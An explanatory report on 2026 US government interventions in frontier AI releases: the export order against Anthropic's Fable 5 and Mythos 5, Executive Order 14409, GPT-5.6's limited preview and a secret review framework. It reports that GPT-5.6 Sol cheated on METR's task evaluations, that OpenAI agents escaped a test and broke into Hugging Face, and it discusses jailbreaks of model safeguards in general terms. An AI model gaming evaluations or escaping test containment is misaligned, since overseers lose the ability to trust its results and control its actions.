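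### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick's letter referred to military-intelligence users but did not explain why these two models in particular were dangerous. Other officials gave reasons in the press and on social media. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the jailbreak gave access to a working cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official said the National Security Agency (NSA) had verified Amazon's findings, according to a Politico report relayed by We Got This Covered. Another official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not reach the level of Mythos.

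Anthropic said the finding was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, said the technique had revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company said every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrower jailbreaks, and that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

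Anthropic published more evidence on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had given the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also reproduce the demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. Anthropic had not mentioned that demonstration in its statement of 12 June.

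Security specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders would normally ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Some signatories worked for companies with a stake in the outcome, such as NVIDIA, a Glasswing partner. But their argument did not depend on Anthropic's word alone, because anyone can try the same tasks on a public model.

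Much of the dispute arose because the two sides were answering different questions. The NSA's reported check supports the claim that the jailbreak worked, which Anthropic did not deny. Anthropic's comparison concerned marginal risk, meaning how much the jailbreak would help an attacker who could already use other models. Anthropic had much better evidence on this question. Its tests could not rule out that a skilled attacker would develop the technique into something worse, but officials' public statements gave no example of Fable 5 doing something that weaker models could not.

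The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use and which had fewer safeguards to bypass. A dispute over those partners may explain it better. Herrera and Nolan cite *Washington Post* reporting that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

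Hostility towards Anthropic may have contributed too. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This could be because of the feud, or because officials believed no other model was comparable.

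### What changed before the government lifted the order

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington within two days of the shutdown, but the first talks had stalled by 16 June. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no developer knows how to build. The government then eased the order in two steps.

| Lutnick's letter | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
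|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence required for all foreign nationals | Licence required for all foreign nationals |
| 26 June | No change | No licence required for organisations on an attached list and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 30 June | No licence required | No licence required |

In the second letter, Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and found appropriate safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time." Axios said it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the jailbreak concerns.

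Four days later, Anthropic said it had worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the Amazon report, and that the classifier blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong."

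If that account is accurate, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards already in place when Lutnick issued the order, so the new classifier alone probably did not change officials' minds. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, lists three promises from Anthropic to which Lutnick gave weight in his letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with computing power for government tests.

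Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Mythos 5 no longer required a licence, but it remained under informal control. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government before restoring the model to its wider group of domestic and foreign partners.

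The dispute had shown that companies and officials lacked a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Glasswing partners, that runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Assessors consider how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 regardless of the other factors. For example, one that let a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability would have scored highly in December 2021, when nobody else could find it, but would score 0 now that every scanner detects it.

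Based on Anthropic's own test results, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have scored 0. Officials may not accept a scale that a developer drafted after losing an argument with them. But the scale requires a comparison with other available tools, and Lutnick's letter contained no such comparison.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The company had a contract to use Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that no existing control covered access to a model in the cloud. It also argued that Fable 5 and its outputs were informational materials, which a separate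 sanctions law protects from government restrictions.

The lawsuit by Legion, an Anthropic customer, was useful because Anthropic had reasons not to sue. Anthropic was negotiating with the officials it would have had to sue, and it was preparing to go public. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the government comes from one side of the dispute.

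The court never decided whether using a model remotely can count as an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again. The next company that gets such a letter will have to choose between obeying within hours and risking penalties while it challenges the claim in court.

### Effects on customers and developers

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", a figure that probably includes everyone who could have selected it in Anthropic's products. Users had access for a little over three days, lost it for eighteen days, and began to regain it on 1 July. Few reliable figures exist on the resulting losses.

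Legion gave the most detailed account of harm to a customer. It called Fable 5 "integral to building and operating its platform" and said that each further day without it disrupted its product and operations, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). No court examined these claims. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it went offline, which limits how much any customer could have depended on it. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online throughout, so most customers could return to the models they had used the week before.

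Switching back still took work, because some software moves to a supplier's newest model automatically and its operators had to find every place where it might call Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check model names, fallback settings and outside services that might still be sending requests to a suspended model. Contracts were little help because, according to Spencer Fane, customers usually get credits for short outages and may be able to end a contract over very long ones, but the eighteen-day suspension fell in between. A similar order against a model that customers had used for a year would do far more damage.

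Security teams also lost access to Mythos 5. Approved American organisations could start getting it back after two weeks, while foreign partners waited longer. Those that already had Claude Mythos Preview could presumably keep using it, since Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models.

Fable 5 was slightly less useful to developers after the order ended because the new classifier, as Anthropic acknowledged, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

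### Whether the order reduced risk

The shutdown prevented any misuse of Fable 5 for eighteen days. It probably gave almost no protection against the technique that Amazon found, because an attacker could get the same results from GPT-5.5 or Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the letter to Anthropic did not affect. The shutdown may also have protected people from worse, unreported jailbreaks. That benefit is impossible to measure, though testers had still not found a universal jailbreak by 30 June.

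The order probably did little to keep the models from the spy agencies that Lutnick named. Axios noted that Anthropic was already blocking access by foreign adversaries. An agency that evaded those blocks by using an American's account would have lost access in the shutdown, but only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality. If Anthropic could have complied exactly as the order required, American accounts would have kept access, including any that a spy agency was using.

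Anthropic's promises could reduce risk for longer because they also apply to future models. Officials who test a model and its safeguards early can raise objections before customers depend on it. But Anthropic had already worked with the government on such testing for nearly two years, and had publicly supported giving the government the power to block unsafe releases through a fair legal process, so officials might have obtained much the same promises without a shutdown.

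The order also changed what companies can expect when someone reports a jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, so other developers now have a strong reason to respond quickly. But a company that finds a flaw in a partner's model may hesitate to tell officials if that could lead to a worldwide shutdown. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their employer had "snitched". An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would now need to go through the administration, which gives developers of the strongest models a reason to consult the government before release.

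## Executive Order 14409 and the limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was already showing the US government its next model, GPT-5.6, when Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. At the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 customers on 26 June 2026, then released it to everyone on 9 July. OpenAI and the White House both called the arrangement voluntary. President Trump had recently signed an executive order to create a voluntary review of the strongest models, but the responsible agencies had not yet set it up.

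### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, is mostly about defending computer networks. Trump signed it on 2 June. Section 3, which covers new AI models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to carry it out.

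Under clause (a), the agencies must set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and fix a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the decision in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Taken literally, the wording lets the director choose only the threshold, but Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reads it as letting the director designate individual models too.

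The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows a great deal about exploits, but outsiders will find its judgements hard to check. The process also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be designated if it was poor at hacking.

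Clause (b) requires the agencies to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a company could ask whether a model it is still developing qualifies. It could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", with protections for the company's secrets. The company and the government could also choose those partners together. The stated aims of early access are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure. Anthropic similarly wanted to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

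Just Security points out that the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. News reports often described it instead as a wait before public release.

Clause (c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department relied on export law when it acted against Anthropic ten days later, so it did not breach clause (c). Section 5 also rules out any right to enforce the order in court.

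### What the order leaves undefined

The order defines a covered frontier model only by a threshold that officials have yet to set. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order leaves unclear what resources the technical work will have. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a developer that disagrees with a designation has little to argue against, because the record is classified and there is no published standard.

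The order also does not define "trusted partner", limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves, or make clear whether the government's own access ends after 30 days. It sets out no procedure for responding if officials find a serious danger during the review.

Just Security warns that the government and a developer could agree to restrict a model to a small group indefinitely. This is possible, though most developers need wide sales to recover the cost of training. The Congressional Research Service warns that a developer could instead decline to take part and release a dangerous model without review.

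### From the request to general release

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 3 June | Four private testing organisations begin to get access to GPT-5.6 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order against Anthropic |
| 24 June | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tells staff about the limited release and speaks with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
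| 25 June | Altman sends staff a memo, and the government's request becomes public |
| 26 June | OpenAI starts the limited preview |
| 7 July | News breaks that the government has cleared a wide release, and OpenAI announces the date |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

Two White House offices made the request: the Office of the National Cyber Director and the office that advises the president on science and technology. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

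Test results give that description some support. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Sol, the strongest, Terra, which was cheaper, and Luna, the cheapest. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards running an attacker's code on a target, Sol scored 73.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview scored 74.2%, Mythos 5 78% and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, 47.9%. However, in OpenAI's tests on Firefox and on Chromium, the software underlying Google's Chrome browser, Sol found flaws and parts of exploits but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

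Altman told staff in a memo, reported by The Information, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sent the government a list of names and got feedback, but they could not give details of how the White House made its choices. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that there were roughly 20 approved customers, none of whom OpenAI had named. It also quoted Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objecting that appointees were deciding "who's in and who's out" without any law or oversight.

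OpenAI complied but objected publicly. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company wrote that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI said it was accepting the restriction as the best route to a wide release within weeks.

The Commerce Department's CAISI then evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 9 July Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did not describe the changes, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* Altman supported government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to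 go more smoothly. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that he also called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

### Whether OpenAI could have refused

The White House denies that it approves releases. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, an official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies." The official said the June order prohibits mandatory licensing. Clause (c) does not prohibit it, but the official was right that the order did not require OpenAI to wait, and no report mentions a licence requirement for GPT-5.6.

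OpenAI also appears to have cooperated willingly, at least at first. A source told Axios that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic shutdown. Altman gave a business reason for cooperating. According to Quartz (2026), he said that a company that wants to sell powerful models widely must be confident in its safety claims "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast".

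On 22 June, four days before the preview, OpenAI updated a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) compared the updated model's strength with that of Mythos. The White House did not visibly object, so the government was evidently not stopping every model that strong. Officials may have been less concerned about the update than about a general release because it was part of OpenAI's work with security companies and researchers.

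OpenAI had begun letting officials examine its models before Anthropic's models went offline, but it openly disliked letting them vet its customers, which is a much larger concession. Sources cited by Tom's Hardware said Lutnick called Altman to warn him against a public release without approval from government agencies. Axios described the conversation more mildly, reporting that Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Less than two weeks earlier, Lutnick had signed the letter that shut down Fable 5.

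OpenAI therefore had good reason to think refusing would be expensive. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licensing scheme with no basis in statute. But an export-control letter takes effect at once, and no court had ruled on the one sent to Anthropic. OpenAI could have lost weeks of sales even if it eventually won. It also behaved as though it needed permission, because it told the public it had received a green light from the government before the general release.

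Several commentators concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. Timothy B. Lee wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the request to OpenAI helped answer whether officials had singled out Anthropic in the earlier shutdown. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the June order had really created an involuntary approval scheme, and that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to pass. Ball was about to join OpenAI, so he had an interest in criticising the delay.

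In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had no real choice, but he thought the White House would have acted the same way without the order. The events fit his account better, because the order's framework did not exist yet and the White House made its request directly. OpenAI did link the preview to the order, but as a temporary measure until the framework was ready.

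No public evidence shows that an official explicitly threatened OpenAI with export controls. Most likely, the company chose to show the government its model and then, under pressure, accepted government vetting of its customers.

### The published test results

The many public test results for GPT-5.6 come from OpenAI and outside testers. None of the accounts of the July clearance cites a published CAISI result, so the public cannot tell what the government's review found.

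OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), released on 9 July, summarises most of the outside testing. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Sol completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended networks if someone had already given it access. The security company Irregular rated Sol's hacking abilities as equal to or slightly stronger than GPT-5.5's. The description "Mythos-like" seems fair based on the ExploitBench score but generous based on Irregular's findings.

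The evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software tasks that Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human would need. Sol cheated so often that the result depended on how METR scored the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

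SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biology, which the order's classified tests will not cover. SecureBio tested a version of Sol close to the released one, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. On three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests, it scored higher than every model SecureBio had tested before.

### Benefits and costs of a thirteen-day delay

The delay gave testers more time to attack the safeguards. The four private organisations had been testing for 23 days when the preview began and for 36 days by the general release. OpenAI also used the preview to find out whether its filters would block legitimate customers, though the preview's 20 or so organisations could reveal only some of the problems the public would meet.

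OpenAI probably tightened its safeguards in this period. According to the summary in the July system card, Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The summary in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), from 26 June, does not include this claim. The tightening may be one of Altman's "many changes", but OpenAI has not said which changes officials requested. Some of the additional blocked activity is harmless, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked request on a weaker model.

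The safeguards still had serious weaknesses at release. OpenAI had run an automated search for universal jailbreaks and tested the best one on a large set of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83% of them. The safeguards initially cut this to 10%, then to zero after further fixes. But the UK institute found other universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

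Officials shut down Fable 5 over a narrow jailbreak, although testers had found no universal one. They then cleared GPT-5.6, for which testers had found several universal jailbreaks. This may be partly because the UK testers saw things that real attackers cannot, such as the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor. Officials may also have judged GPT-5.6 less capable than Fable 5. Without the government's test results or criteria, outsiders cannot check whether it treated the two companies consistently.

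OpenAI's thirteen-day preview was too short to give defenders much of a head start. Even after seven months of Project Glasswing, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws reported to them. OpenAI also did not name the preview customers, so it is unclear how many of them maintained important software.

The delay did only modest harm to most users, because they could keep using GPT-5.5, although they could not turn to Fable 5 until 1 July. It also covered the two cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, for which the safety reasons for delay were weaker. Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, so customers who would have switched paid roughly double for thirteen more days. Luna scored 33.2% on ExploitBench, well below the 47.9% scored by GPT-5.5, which was already public. It scored close to GPT-5.5 or lower on other hacking tests, so holding it back probably did almost nothing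 to limit attackers.

How much the delay hurt OpenAI is harder to estimate. Ball argues that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay shortens the time it has to do so. If that period lasts three months, thirteen days is about a seventh of it. The loss would be smaller if the government delayed OpenAI's rivals equally. Mowshowitz notes that developers keep training new models while they wait, and considers the first few weeks mostly "free" because companies need some of that time to prepare a release anyway. He worries more about longer delays. He estimates that American developers are roughly nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a two-month wait before each release would cut the lead in publicly available models to about seven.

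## The unpublished review framework and the trusted-partner list

When the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, federal agencies were still writing the voluntary review framework that Executive Order 14409 required. They finished it by the 1 August 2026 deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Almost everything the public knows about its contents comes from unnamed people who attended briefings.

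### What the framework reportedly contains

*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that White House staff went through the framework on 4 August with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources also mentioned a variety of smaller companies, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room. Sources told Axios in September that nobody was allowed to scan or photograph the document, so even the companies that have seen it rely largely on memory.

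People briefed on the framework described these terms to Axios and to Nolan:

| Subject | Reported term | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What either phrase means |
| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release | What follows if officials find a serious danger |
| Version reviewed | As close as possible to the one the public will get | Whether officials ever see earlier versions |
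| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | What each agency does |
| Security | High-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Who runs the storage |
| Staff | Limits on employees' access during the review | Whose employees |
| Trusted partners | Early access to the model | Who they are |

The vague definition makes it hard for a developer to know whether the framework applies to its next model. One source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition may also be broader than the order, because a national security risk could include help with biological weapons, while the order's classified tests measure only hacking ability. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the framework more narrowly, as applying to closed models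 with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities.

The limit on employees could be the strictest term, depending on whose employees it covers. If it applies to government staff, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. Nolan reads it as a restriction on the developer's own staff, which would be a much bigger step because developers use unreleased models for their own work. Delaying a public release does not address the risks of that internal use. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Nolan notes that an unreleased model was partly responsible.

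Even on Nolan's reading, the limit would come late, because officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. By then, a developer may have been using the model internally for weeks. Reviewing a late version lets officials test roughly what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes real-world harm, according to Axios' sources. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but Congress has passed no comparable law.

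### Gold Eagle and the approval of partners

The executive order also led to Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, traces the clearinghouse to section 2(d) of the order. The Treasury hosts it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

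Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from software makers, open-source projects and companies such as banks and utilities. It coordinates checks on the reports, ranks the flaws by urgency and tells defenders what to repair. The White House (2026) also wants it to reduce duplicate scanning, where several organisations search the same code for the same flaws.

Project Glasswing had shown the need for such a clearinghouse. Maintainers received thousands of reports, and Claude rated many more of the flaws as serious than the maintainers did. A reliable ranking could direct volunteers to the most urgent repairs, but they would still have to make those repairs themselves. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that the announcement did not make clear how companies would join or how the clearinghouse would protect sensitive information.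 A central list of unrepaired flaws in banks and power companies would be very valuable to an attacker.

Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the government was also taking control of who could use restricted models. CNBC's two unnamed sources said that partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need government approval, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Quartz, relaying the same report, described Gold Eagle as the body that would choose the partners.

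A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that nobody in government approves the release of AI models. This only partly answers the report, because CNBC's sources were talking about approval of partners, not releases. The White House's launch statement, however, gives Gold Eagle no power over access to models.

The government had approved partners before. In June officials approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 and gave OpenAI feedback on its preview customers for GPT-5.6. There is less evidence that approval was a general requirement. In October Anthropic opened its restricted models to individuals doing defensive work, aiming to decide on applications within two days, and mentioned government participation only in reviews for its most sensitive tier. Officials probably could not have vetted all those users. The government may have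 dropped the approval requirement by then, applied it only to organisations that get a model before launch, or never imposed it as CNBC described it.

### Seeking trusted-partner status

Trusted partners can use the strongest models before the public can. A bank could use the time to find flaws in its own systems, and a software company could start building products before its competitors. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

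The administration has published neither criteria for trusted partners nor a list of them, so a company cannot easily judge its chances of acceptance or what membership would involve. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that partners may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to continuing collaboration with the government. A developer's approval may not be enough, since the order lets the developer and the government choose partners together.

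As a remedy, Mingyan Liu proposes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NIST, the civilian standards agency, consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A company that runs part of the power grid, for example, could then see whether that work qualified it.

Officials could publish the basic qualifications and keep some of their background checks secret, because published criteria might help a front company prepare a convincing application. Anthropic already publishes its requirements for firms that want to use its models for test attacks, and the government could be at least that specific.

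### How developers released models from September

OpenAI made the main decision about the timing of GPT-6 Astra, its next major model after GPT-5.6. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety framework. It slowed development while it improved safeguards. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

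OpenAI then paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before deployment. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws and develop exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

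Two days later OpenAI released Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. It said paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

How long the public waited for a model did not depend on its capability alone. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 below the critical level, but the model spent thirteen days in a preview for about 20 customers. Astra reached the critical level and was due to go on general sale within days. OpenAI had spent almost four weeks on extra testing and safeguards before Astra's launch and held back the model's most dangerous abilities, which partly explains the difference.

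OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cited a US government review of Astra. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that this review was voluntary and disclaimed any power of preclearance. A source told Axios that the framework relies on developers wanting to stay in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

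Anthropic continued to offer one model to the public and another to approved users. In early September it released Fable 5.1 to the public and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In November it announced the next pair in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Fable 5.2 became one of the strongest publicly available models.

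In July, Google also said it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users on 28 October, when *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, ranked it first on the company's index. The limited launch does not show whether Google or the government chose the users, because companies also limit previews for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

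In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

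OpenAI gave its own test results as the reason for both of its delays after GPT-5.6. The government evidently did not need to order every delay, but its influence over companies' private decisions is hard to measure.

### A public accord alongside the secret framework

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported. It remained secret on 13 October, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress listed basic questions that nobody outside the process could answer, including which models the framework covers and who has access to the document (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, 2026).

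Meanwhile, the administration had made a separate, public agreement. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI division of SpaceX, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its four points focus on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the result as continued self-regulation. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

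The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed deadlines with a White House task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

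An auditor could find a problem that leads a company to delay a model. But each company hires its own auditor, the auditor has no deadline, and the agreement is voluntary. The December commitments also cover only how companies supervise themselves, not who should get a new model first or how an organisation can object if it is left out.

### The case against secrecy

Critics of the unpublished framework come from both left and right. The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules for AI, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration was building a licensing regime "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the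 Biden administration's policy.

The government has a reasonable case for keeping part of the process secret. The order classifies the hacking tests and the threshold for coverage. If developers knew which tasks were in the tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence agencies could learn from the tests which abilities American officials fear most. Publishing how the government stores unreleased models would also help someone steal them.

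Those reasons do not justify withholding the whole framework. An attacker would learn little from rules on confidentiality, review length or partner selection. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", but did not identify any harm from publication. The administration could publish the general rules and remove the sensitive passages.

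Without published criteria or a list of partners, outsiders would also struggle to tell a security decision from political favouritism. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while refusing the Democratic National Committee, or a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's, perhaps one in which his family had invested. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but it cites the administration's feud with the company as a reason for distrust.

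Companies that lose out also have no clear way to appeal. The order creates no rights that they can enforce in court. Informal pressure is harder to challenge, because American courts usually review an agency's formal decisions, and a phone call asking a company to wait may not count as one. A company that wants to become a trusted partner is even worse placed, since it may never learn that officials considered and rejected it.

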